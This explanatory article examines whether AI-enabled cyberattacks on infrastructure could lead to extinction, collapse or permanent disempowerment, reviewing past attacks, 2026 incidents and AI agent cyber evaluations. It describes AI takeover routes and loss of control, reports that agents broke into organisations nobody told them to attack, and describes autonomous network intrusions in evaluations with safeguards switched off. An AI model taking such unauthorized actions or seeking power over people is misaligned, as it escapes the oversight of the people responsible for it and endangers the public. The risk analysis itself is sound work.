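# From AI-enabled cyberattacks on infrastructure to human extinction: which scenarios are existential, and when AI would no longer need people

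## What would make a cyberattack existential?

A cyberattack on critical infrastructure is an attempt to use computers to disrupt systems that a society cannot go long without, such as electricity, water, food supply, hospitals, payments and communications. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to recover or to shape its own future. Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) connect the two, arguing that AI systems could do much of an attacker's work and that modern societies depend on so few networks that a local failure might spread widely. But several steps separate a failed power grid from an existential catastrophe, and good evidence for one step is usually not evidence for the others.

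### Infrastructure, control systems and agents

The usual definition of critical infrastructure comes from a 2001 US law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the law covers systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health and safety. *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, from CISA, the US agency that coordinates their protection, lists 16 sectors, including energy, water, health care, banking, dams, farming and chemicals. Private companies own much of this infrastructure. The label is broad and is a poor guide to how bad an attack would be. A Department of Homeland Security database of critical assets came to include petting zoos and water parks as it grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006.

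An industrial control system is the set of computers that operates physical equipment such as pumps, valves, breakers and turbines. Many intrusions never reach these systems. For example, stealing a water company's customer records does harm but doesn't interrupt the water supply.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little or no human direction. Unlike a simple chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent chooses a step, acts, examines the result and continues without asking for approval each time. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat this autonomy as a matter of engineering and deployment, and do not assume that the system is conscious or hostile. They also distinguish how much freedom operators grant an agent from how reliably it uses that freedom. An agent with broad permissions may still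 be bad at long tasks.

### Misuse and loss of control

AI can enter an attack in two quite different ways. In misuse, people do harm with an AI system that works as they intend. In loss of control, AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot stop them. A criminal gang that directs an agent to break into a water company's network is misusing it. If an agent breaks into the same network although nobody asked it to, and its operators cannot halt it, they have lost control. (If they notice and shut it down within the hour, that is an unauthorized action and a bad sign, but it falls short of loss of control in this sense.)

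Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorts dangers partly by intent, which separates misuse from accident, and partly by whether the harm comes from humans, AI or some combination. Under this scheme, cyber offence and sudden loss of control are separate risks with different remedies. A developer can hinder misuse by checking who its customers are, but these checks don't help when an agent goes wrong while working for an honest customer. Being able to see what agents are doing helps more in that case. Making AI systems more obedient doesn't prevent misuse, because an obedient system would also follow an attacker's instructions.

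Misuse scenarios and scenarios in which AI pursues its own goals also depend on different assumptions about what AI can do. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out that arguments about AI pursuing its own goals typically rest on the assumption that systems match or surpass humans across a wide range of tasks. Misuse doesn't require such systems, because a human attacker can supply the planning that the AI lacks. The two scenarios can overlap, since a person might start an attack with an AI agent and then find that it no longer responds to commands.

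### Three permanent outcomes

Swoboda and colleagues find that writers on AI risk, both believers and sceptics, often use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. Chin defines a catastrophic risk as one that threatens widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Existential risks are the subset of these that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

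Swoboda and colleagues would reserve "existential" mainly for extinction, because most of the public argument is about extinction. That definition is clear, but some proposed routes from cyberattack to catastrophe leave survivors, and it would exclude them before anyone had examined them. The wider usage, which goes back to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, therefore suits cyberattacks better. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three endpoints within it.

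*Extinction* is the death of every human being. If a worldwide failure of power and transport led to a famine that killed several billion people, but scattered farming and fishing communities survived, the disaster would be worse than any in history but would not be extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki apply this definition strictly. In their view, humanity would not yet be extinct if the survivors could no longer have children, although it would become extinct without some remedy.

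*Irreversible collapse* is the end of organised civilization without later recovery, though some people survive. If an attack ruined the industry of a whole continent, tens of millions died, and the survivors lived in poverty for a century before their descendants rebuilt, the collapse would be long but not irreversible. Recovery does not have to bring back present-day institutions or technology, but people must regain the capacity for a viable future.

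*Permanent disempowerment* means that people survive but lose for good any real influence over what happens to them. If governments handed rationing, policing and repairs to automated systems during a blackout that killed millions, then took those powers back two years later, the loss of control would be only temporary. Sienicki and Sienicki count the endpoint as reached only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. This could happen without a disaster, even if humanity were numerous, healthy and rich.

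So whether a catastrophe is existential depends on whether its damage is permanent, not on how many people it kills. Extinction has a clear test, but permanence is harder to establish for the other two endpoints. They involve a claim about the whole of the future, which no period of waiting can confirm. A society that has not recovered after fifty years could still recover later. Anyone who calls a collapse irreversible therefore has to explain what would keep the survivors from rebuilding.

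### From attack to permanent outcome

Sienicki and Sienicki set out the chain that leads from a hazardous event to one of these endpoints. Applied to a cyberattack, it runs as follows:

attack → physical effect → spread → failed intervention → civilization-scale harm → failed recovery → permanent outcome

They mainly ask for a separate argument, from evidence or theory, for each step in the causal chain. Showing that an AI agent can break into a network supports only the beginning of that chain.

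The attack must first change something outside the computers, such as stopping a pump or forcing a hospital to turn patients away. The effect must then spread, which can happen in two ways. One failure may cause the next, because communications need electricity, deliveries need communications, and hospitals and food shops need deliveries. Alternatively, many services may share a weakness, such as the same software, and fail together without one causing another to fail. Simultaneous failures therefore do not prove a cascade. Sienicki and Sienicki cite a 2010 network model in which coupled networks are more fragile than the same networks on their own, but they caution that a model shows only a possible mechanism. Whether real grids and telephone systems behave that way depends on their connections and safeguards.

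Meanwhile, operators switch to manual procedures, isolate the damaged part or find other suppliers. The chain continues only if these efforts fail, and the most convincing reason they might is that repair often depends on the thing that is broken. For example, crews need communications to coordinate, even when communications are what they have to repair. Backups that look separate may rely on the same network. A country can also still have engineers and spare parts but be unable to get them where they are needed.

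There is some evidence from the Second World War of how strong this barrier is. According to the Congressional Research Service, Allied planners searched for the few industrial targets whose destruction would cripple the enemy economy, but had persistent difficulty finding them. Even when raids hit their targets, the economy's resilience often limited their effect. That economy did not run on shared software, so the comparison is limited, but it is evidence against the idea that a complex society has one obvious point of failure.

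If intervention also fails, the harm may reach civilizational scale. Beyond showing how damage grows, the argument must now explain why what survives would not be enough for humanity to recover. Past disasters are of limited help here, because they killed enormous numbers of people without ending humanity. They show that recovery has been possible, but they don't guarantee it next time.

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) gives an earlier and simpler version of the chain. It matches prevention to how a catastrophe starts, response to how it reaches global scale, and resilience to how it reaches everyone. Resilience comes largely from the fact that humans live all over the planet, some go for months without outside contact, and some have several years of food in store. To cause extinction, a catastrophe must kill everybody or prevent a long-term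 recovery. An engineered virus is at least a candidate, because it can pass from person to person. It is harder to see how a power failure would reach everyone, since it does most harm to the people who depended on the power.

The order of the steps can vary. Some may happen together, and a permanent loss may occur during the catastrophe instead of after it. Gradual disempowerment may happen without any attack, as people hand over decisions, lose the ability to challenge them, and at some point lose the means to take them back.

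Sienicki and Sienicki also put the accounting into a formula. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, let E be the event that at least one of the three endpoints comes about, and let Q be the probability of avoiding all three given that C happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The first term covers permanent losses that accompany a catastrophe, and the second covers permanent losses without one, such as gradual disempowerment. Hypothetically, if the chance of the catastrophe were 10 percent, the first term would be 0.1 percent with Q at 99 percent and 5 percent with Q at 50 percent. Two people who agree on the danger of an AI-enabled disaster could therefore differ fiftyfold on the existential risk from it, only because they disagree about recovery.

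The formula is true of any two events, so it cannot show that the catastrophe caused the permanent loss. Q alone can also mislead. If better defences prevent most of the milder disasters, the remaining ones will be worse on average, and Q will fall even though the world has become safer.

In their conceptual paper, Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate the probability of extinction or assign calibrated scores to the failures they describe. Readers can use their chain to find a gap in a scenario, but not to learn whether something could fill it. A step with no argument to support it is unproven, but it may still be possible.

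### A scenario held against the chain

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" AI catastrophes, in which an extremely capable system overwhelms humanity in one abrupt event, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms weaken a society until some trigger makes it collapse. In its fictional accumulative scenario, set in 2040, fabricated media have degraded public debate, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack that hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots follow, governments turn inward, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

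The scenario is strongest in the middle, where years of distrust explain why the response fails. Many blackout scenarios simply assume that failure. The end is weaker. Kasirzadeh herself raises the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without extinction or unrecoverable loss. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when a regional outbreak became a global emergency. That is a fair reason to expect a collapse to spread. Tight connections might also slow recovery, since a failure everywhere at once would leave no healthy region to send help. But she does not give a mechanism that would prevent recovery permanently.

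### Four routes and two questions

Proposed ways a cyberattack could lead to a permanent outcome fall into four groups. The loss of infrastructure might be sufficient by itself if people went without food, water and medicine for long enough. Smaller failures might accumulate, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario, until a society could no longer recover from the next one. An attack might escalate into a deadlier threat, such as nuclear war. Or it might be part of an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over human societies, whether or not they kill anyone.

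For all four, the question is which step turns a disaster into a permanent loss. If AI systems are supposed to take that step, it also matters whether they could do so while they still depend on people. Human workers provide the electricity, cooling and replacement parts that the systems' computers need. The researcher Ajeya Cotra considers AI self-sufficient once it has enough machines, power and industry to keep running and multiplying if every human died. Until then, an AI system that permanently wrecked the infrastructure would lose what it needs to run.

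## How much harm have cyberattacks on infrastructure done so far?

The worst cyberattacks on infrastructure have cut power to a few hundred thousand homes and businesses for a few hours, cost companies about $10 billion, and contributed to deaths in hospitals, possibly dozens. No single attack did all of these things. Some attacks had physical effects and a few spread, but people repaired the damage before it became permanent. None came close to civilization-scale harm. For larger scenarios, the factors that kept the damage small matter more than the totals, because AI might weaken some of those factors.

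### From Ukraine's grid to London's hospitals

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut the power at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. US prosecutors later attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence. About 225,000 customers lost electricity for one to six hours. Engineers stopped using their remote controls, drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. The attack caused no known deaths. Two months later, the companies were still running their networks without their full automation.

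The same hackers attempted a more ambitious attack on 17 December 2016 but achieved less. They hit a single transmission substation near Kyiv, and the city lost about a fifth of its electricity supply for a little over an hour, until staff again restored it by hand. Analysts at Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems, later argued that the hackers had meant to cause lasting physical damage. If so, the outage was short because the attack partly failed, and the hackers wanted to do more harm than they did.

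NotPetya, malicious software that wiped computers, struck on 27 June 2017. Its makers, again Russian military hackers according to US prosecutors, aimed it at Ukraine, but it reached companies around the world within hours and damaged some Russian ones too. Staff at Chernobyl had to measure radiation by hand. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days and put its losses at up to $300 million. By luck, a power cut in Ghana had taken one server offline before the attack, and that server held the only undamaged copy of data that Maersk needed to rebuild its network.

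The White House estimated that NotPetya cost $10 billion in total, little more than a hundredth of one percent of the world's output in 2017, the year of the attack. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, John Halstead of the Centre for Governance of AI describes it as potentially the costliest cyberattack in history, and says that other very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The $10 billion figure is rough. Surnow cautions in *Who Pays?* that such costs are difficult to estimate and that the ones companies report are probably too low. Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the US East Coast, paid its attackers $4.4 million in 2021, but that sum excludes the cost of shutting the pipeline for five days.

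Deaths from cyberattacks are harder to count than financial losses, because the people most at risk from an attack on a hospital are already ill. On 3 June 2024, a criminal gang attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals in south-east London, with ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays. Two hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. Staff could not match patients' blood as quickly as usual, so the health service appealed for donors with type O blood, which doctors can give to almost anyone. Full service took months to return, and Synnovis estimated its own costs at about £33 million. A year after the attack, King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died during the disruption. Its investigators listed several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because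 of the attack.

It is not always clear whether an attack caused a death. When ransomware closed the emergency department of a Düsseldorf hospital in 2020, an ambulance took a woman to a more distant hospital, where she died. Prosecutors opened a homicide inquiry but could not show that the delay had killed her. Statistical comparisons can detect deaths that investigators cannot trace to an attack. The health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on US hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Most Medicare patients are over 65, so including younger patients would raise the number, but probably not enough to change its order of magnitude.

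### Water systems and supermarkets in 2026

Attackers targeted more than 100 US water systems in July 2026, according to CISA (TechRadar, *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*, 2026). Minnesota reported at least 30 incidents on 26 and 27 July (The Straits Times, *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked*). In an alert on 30 July, CISA (2026) reported that the attacks had locked operators out of their equipment and led to boil-water notices and sustained manual operation.

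Some utilities also suffered flooding and lost water pressure, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Losing pressure is dangerous because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. How badly a utility suffered depended partly on whether its staff could switch to manual control, which many could. ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* credits the plants' teams with isolating the affected systems in time to prevent a major threat to public health. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* reports that officials had no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe. Security experts suspected hackers linked to Iran, but federal officials did not formally blame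 anyone, and President Trump said he did not believe Iran was involved.

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies jointly warned that hackers were using AI to write tools for attacking the controllers in industrial control systems (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). The targets included factories, energy and water companies, chemical plants and food producers. The agencies judge that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to make such tools, but they do not measure the difference.

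CISA's July alert describes real disruption but does not mention AI. The August activity involved AI, but the agencies thought it was probably reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI likewise describes the August activity as mainly scouting and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. Siemens, whose controllers were the subject of the warning, told reporters that it had not seen more attacks than usual or any unknown flaws in its products, according to TechCentral.ie. The company has a commercial reason to be reassuring, but its statement is consistent with the agencies' warning, which was about the use of known weaknesses.

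The attack on French supermarkets did more visible damage. On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, hackers remotely overheated refrigerators and freezers in hundreds of shops. Some units stayed at 50°C for around six hours, according to NDTV Profit's *France Supermarkets Hit By Cyberattack As Hackers Raise Fridge Temperatures To 50°C* (2026). Early counts of the affected shops differ. Reuters reported about 150 Intermarché shops, while Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026) reports at least 300 shops across Intermarché and its sister brand Netto, plus over 100 at Coopérative U. Le Monde counted more than 500 across all chains, according to Okezone's *Hacker Retas Pendingin Supermarket di Seluruh Prancis, Kerugian Ratusan Miliar Rupiah* (2026).

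Shops threw away their fresh and frozen food, and some closed temporarily. Intermarché's chief executive thought the losses could reach tens of millions of euros across France. Eastern Eye's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack that overheated fridges and destroyed food* reports that Paris prosecutors said the attack had also started fires, but that Intermarché's owner knew of none at its own shops. No deaths were reported. Days later, the attackers were still unidentified, and Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* found no confirmed evidence that they had used AI.

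So many shops failed together because they relied on the same make of refrigeration controller. One attack on that equipment reached several competing companies in a single night, without the failure spreading from one company to another. The same equipment was used abroad, and British intelligence's cyber division later helped secure tens of thousands of refrigerators and freezers in the UK.

### The outages of November 2026

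A month later, a run of failures in the United States looked to many people like the large attack they had been expecting. The companies and officials responsible gave more ordinary causes, according to Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*, Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks* and Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026).

| Date | What failed | Effect | Cause given |
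|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | Email and office services down for 24 to 36 hours, depending on the report | Dormant software defect, extra traffic and reduced server capacity |
| 13 November | US air traffic communications | No take-offs nationwide for about four hours | New router that overloaded an old network |
| 13–14 November | Workday, which makes payroll and personnel software | Employees could not log in | Test of a disaster recovery site |
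| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Delayed payments | Software bug in the bank's own hardware |
| 17 November | The National Security Agency's internal classified network | Network down | Scheduled maintenance |
| 17 November | Apple | Users lost access to iCloud and the App Store | Software update |

The halt to flights did the most damage. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counted about 12,500 cancellations that day, not all caused by the halt, according to UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026). The flight-tracking company FlightAware counted closer to 9,200. Some radio and radar links kept working, and all of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. Engineers stabilised the network by isolating the faulty routers. The Transportation Secretary put the economic cost in the billions, so a router mistake may have cost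 more than nearly every deliberate cyberattack on record.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the outages were not a cyberattack. Outside experts were less sure. Herbert Lin of Stanford University says in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) that a common cause is very unlikely but can't be ruled out. In the same article, T.J. Marlin, who runs a security company, calls pure coincidence statistically improbable. Marlin's argument would be stronger if somebody had chosen the list of systems in advance. Large computer systems fail often, and once two famous ones had failed in two days, reporters were bound to notice others that would normally have got little attention. The National Weather Service's website joined the list after about an hour of disruption. The specific causes also count against an attack, especially for the air traffic network, where engineers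 traced the problem to particular equipment.

Another explanation is that AI caused the outages indirectly, by finding software flaws so quickly that companies rushed out repairs that broke things. Clayton attributed the outages to many organisations updating old systems, and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, pointed to the pressure AI puts on companies to fix everything at once. This is plausible, but the published causes support it only weakly. Microsoft traced its defect to July and found no sign of AI involvement. The FAA's contractor was installing new equipment, and Workday was running a drill. Only the failures at Apple and the National Security Agency directly followed an update or maintenance, and nobody has shown that AI was the reason for that work. The November outages were therefore mostly faults people introduced while changing complicated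 systems, though hurried AI-driven repairs may have contributed.

Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, finds the failures worrying even if all of them were accidents. If a small human error can stop a whole country's flights, he asks, how much easier would it be for someone who was trying? He is right that the failures show how much depends on single pieces of equipment. But an attacker would first have to find the right piece, get access to it unnoticed, and then keep it broken while engineers worked to isolate it.

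### Why the damage has stayed small

Cyberattacks have done far less harm than early theorists expected. In 1993, John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of the RAND Corporation announced that cyberwar, or war fought through computer networks, was coming, and the idea shaped thinking about security for nearly twenty years. *AI and Cyber*, an article from the British defence think-tank RUSI, recounts how the scholar Thomas Rid then replied that cyberwar had never happened, was not happening, and was unlikely to happen. Erik Gartzke added that a foreign power would start a cyberwar against the United States only if it was also prepared to face the conventional American military. That risk would deter a terrorist group much less than a government, which has territory and an army to lose.

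Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) accept in *The End of the Gray Zone?* that cyberattacks have so far achieved less in war than attackers hoped, though they believe AI will change this. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its cyberattacks on communications and energy did limited damage, and the Ukrainians recovered quickly. Cyberattacks helped more in wars between very unequal sides, such as Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008, but even there they supported the soldiers who decided the outcome.

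Part of the reason is that much of the damage is reversible. An attack that wipes a computer or changes its settings usually leaves the pump or transformer intact, and staff can reinstall the software if they have a clean copy, though the Maersk case shows that this is not guaranteed. Manual operation gives them time to do it. Ukrainian engineers and American water workers both kept services going without their usual computers. Working by hand protects people less when the work is urgent. The London hospitals also had manual fallbacks, but theirs were slow enough to put patients in danger.

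Attackers also face what the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer named the "subversive trilemma", a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Speed is how quickly they can prepare and act, intensity is how much harm they do, and control is how well they can steer the system and limit the effects to what they intended. The trade-off arises because hackers do not own the system they attack, so they have to learn how to make it do harm while staying hidden. Maschmeyer, as quoted by Bahrami and colleagues, holds that "a gain in one variable tends to produce losses across the other two". Attackers who hurry have less time to learn the system, so they are likely to do less harm or cause effects they did not intend. Those who aim for greater harm must usually interfere with more of the system, which takes longer and raises the risk of discovery.

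The Ukrainian cases fit the trilemma well. The 2015 attackers spent at least six months inside the companies' networks and kept enough control to cut the power when they wanted, but the outage lasted only a few hours. In 2016 they aimed for greater intensity and apparently lost control of the result. NotPetya was fast and did enormous harm, but its makers could not keep it within Ukraine or even out of Russia. The trilemma is only a tendency, so better tools could make the trade-off less severe on every side.

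### Which limits AI could relax

Bahrami and colleagues argue that cyberattacks are limited by how much the people carrying them out can do. There are only so many analysts to study targets, and one team can run only so many operations at once. AI could do much of this work faster and on many targets at the same time. The researchers propose comparing the velocity of attack with the velocity of recovery, as a ratio Va/Vr. For example, suppose engineers can restore four substations a day. They can catch up if attackers disable two a day, but if attackers disable eight, the blackout grows, even though each failure is reversible. Bahrami and colleagues conclude that AI could in effect make reversible damage "strategically permanent".

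This is the best argument that the past is a poor guide, but it depends on attackers being able to hit the same equipment repeatedly. After the first attack, the Ukrainian engineers worked the switches by hand, and while they did, the hackers could not undo their work remotely. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses. And "permanent" here means for as long as a conflict lasts, not that civilization could never recover. The paper is a conceptual argument supported by case studies, and several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security tools. Neither fact refutes the argument, but nobody has yet shown an attack outpacing recovery for any length of time.

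AI would probably help attackers most with speed, since so much of their preparation is reading and writing code. It is less clear that AI would give them more control. Bahrami and colleagues say it could, but by control they mean mainly the ability to strike repeatedly and to deter an enemy, whereas Maschmeyer means command over the effects. More automated attacks could improve that ability while reducing command over the effects. Real plants also differ from their manuals. The United States and Israel spent years preparing Stuxnet, the software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program in 2009, and built a physical copy of the machines to test it on. AI might shorten the study of a plant, but it would not remove the uncertainty about how that plant will react.

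It also would not remove hand-operated switches or the crews who know how to use them. Defenders could lose these protections by cutting staff or replacing manual controls, even if AI played no part.

Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, told the Financial Times that things are not as bad as people like to imagine but worse than most people realise, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. He thinks talk of AI-caused catastrophe distracts from the criminals and governments who already use AI to attack. In his view, industrial equipment is often badly protected because it used to be so hard to attack, and language models now help hackers understand it. He thinks defenders could win but doesn't expect them to. Lee sells protection for this equipment, so he has an interest in saying that things are worse than most people realise. His claim that they are not as bad as people imagine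 runs against that interest, which makes it more credible. But he is judging which danger is more urgent, and this doesn't show that an AI-caused catastrophe is impossible.

Figures from the same article support his view of the present. Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company, tracked about 1,500 cases of cyber extortion in 2020, 7,100 in 2025, and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. Some of the attackers may have used AI tools, but the company found no case in which AI ran the attack by itself. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry outbreak of 2017, says that ordinary hackers mostly use AI to trick people into giving up their passwords, because that works and costs almost nothing. But he suspects that the most capable states are stockpiling their best methods for later. If he is right, the absence of a very large attack is decent evidence about what criminals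 can do, since they use what they have, but much weaker evidence about what a government could do in a major war.

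## How much of a cyberattack can AI agents carry out without people?

In tests, the best AI agents can take over a well-protected simulated company network without human help once testers have connected them to it. In the real attacks investigators have described, agents do much of the technical work, but people still choose the aims. Agents have also broken into real organisations that nobody told them to attack. No one has shown that agents can disrupt many defended physical sites at once and keep them disrupted, as the larger infrastructure scenarios require.

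### Simulated company networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers can watch an attack from beginning to end. Testers used to rely on separate puzzles, each with a weakness to find and use. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that such puzzles are too simple for judging advanced AI and poorly represent the monitoring that real attackers face. A real attack can also take dozens of steps. An agent that succeeded at each of 32 steps 95 percent of the time, without retries, would complete all of them in only about one attempt in five.

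*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) is the newest range result from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. The range, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and an agent wins by gaining administrative control of the research computers. The designers did not deliberately build in a route to that goal, so the agents had to find their own. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

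Two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardened cyber range every time they completed a run. The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The agents formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

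| Published | Range | Model | Full successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Zero Energy (protected company network) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones (weakly defended company network) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
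| May 2026 | Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |

The Zero Energy result has large caveats. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a mistake in the set-up placed the agents further inside the network than AISI intended, so the test skipped part of the break-in. The testers had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network ran automatic protection software, but nobody was watching it, and no person or AI responded to the attack.

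However, many real networks are easier targets than Zero Energy, which had none of the old, half-forgotten systems that real companies accumulate. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. But he also says, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the test gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. This is probably the most important caveat for infrastructure, since staff limited the damage at the American water plants in July.

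The safeguards that were disabled offer limited reassurance because they protect only models that a company keeps under its own control. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's monitoring. AISI found in July 2026 that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh therefore expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

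### From office computers to machinery

AISI's earlier ranges were easier, but one of them is more relevant to infrastructure. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. Across ten attempts it averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

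The other range, Cooling Tower, tests whether an agent can reach an industrial control system from ordinary office computers. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, before reaching the control system. AISI therefore warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

A month later, a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, the first success by any model, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. This is the best public evidence that an agent can make the crossing by itself. But the test used a small network with no defenders, and the agent already had access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result is also little evidence of how a real plant would respond to an agent's commands.

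The pace of improvement is easier to establish than the current limit of what agents can do. AISI estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete with 80 percent success, measured by the time a human expert would need. Its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed better than both trends predicted.

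These estimates come from self-contained tasks, only six of which would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests could no longer show where its reliability would fall. Each model also had a fairly small computing budget, so the tests probably understate what it could do with a larger one.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates its own models for their ability to attack computers. In February 2026, as a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first "High" model, and on 1 September it gave GPT-6 Astra the top rating, "Critical". Under the 2025 version of its rules, a model gets that rating only if it could, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

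OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unreported flaws.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models, gives a more qualified assessment. It reports that the model found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices and posed a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This is hard to reconcile with the Critical rating, though the disagreement may be partly about what counts as "hardened", which has no standard measure. Both sets of results are mainly about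 finding flaws in programs, which is only one part of an attack on a power company.

### Attacks by people who use agents

On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a program that coordinates several AI agents to break into networks. Its developer released it in July for authorised security testing and withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate. According to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, a user states a goal in ordinary language and the agents carry it out with little further input. ARTEX has no AI model of its own and connects to other companies' models. The FBI found that attackers mostly used cheap Chinese models, so they did not need the world's strongest ones.

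Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* adds that ARTEX is noisy enough to set off alerts but may finish before anyone can respond to them. The targets have included energy and health care organisations, though IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* notes that the FBI did not name any hospital as a confirmed victim.

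The number of victims depends on what one counts. In one campaign, which Microsoft attributed to a group aligned with China, attackers targeted the customers of a backup service. They attempted more than 2,250 sign-ins, which some reports gave as the number of customer environments they had accessed. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised environments. The same article gives more than 200 targets and at least nine breaches for another Chinese group, which the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, while The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* gives about 140 breaches in 11 days. Even the low figures show one group attacking many targets at once, which Bahrami and colleagues expected AI to make possible.

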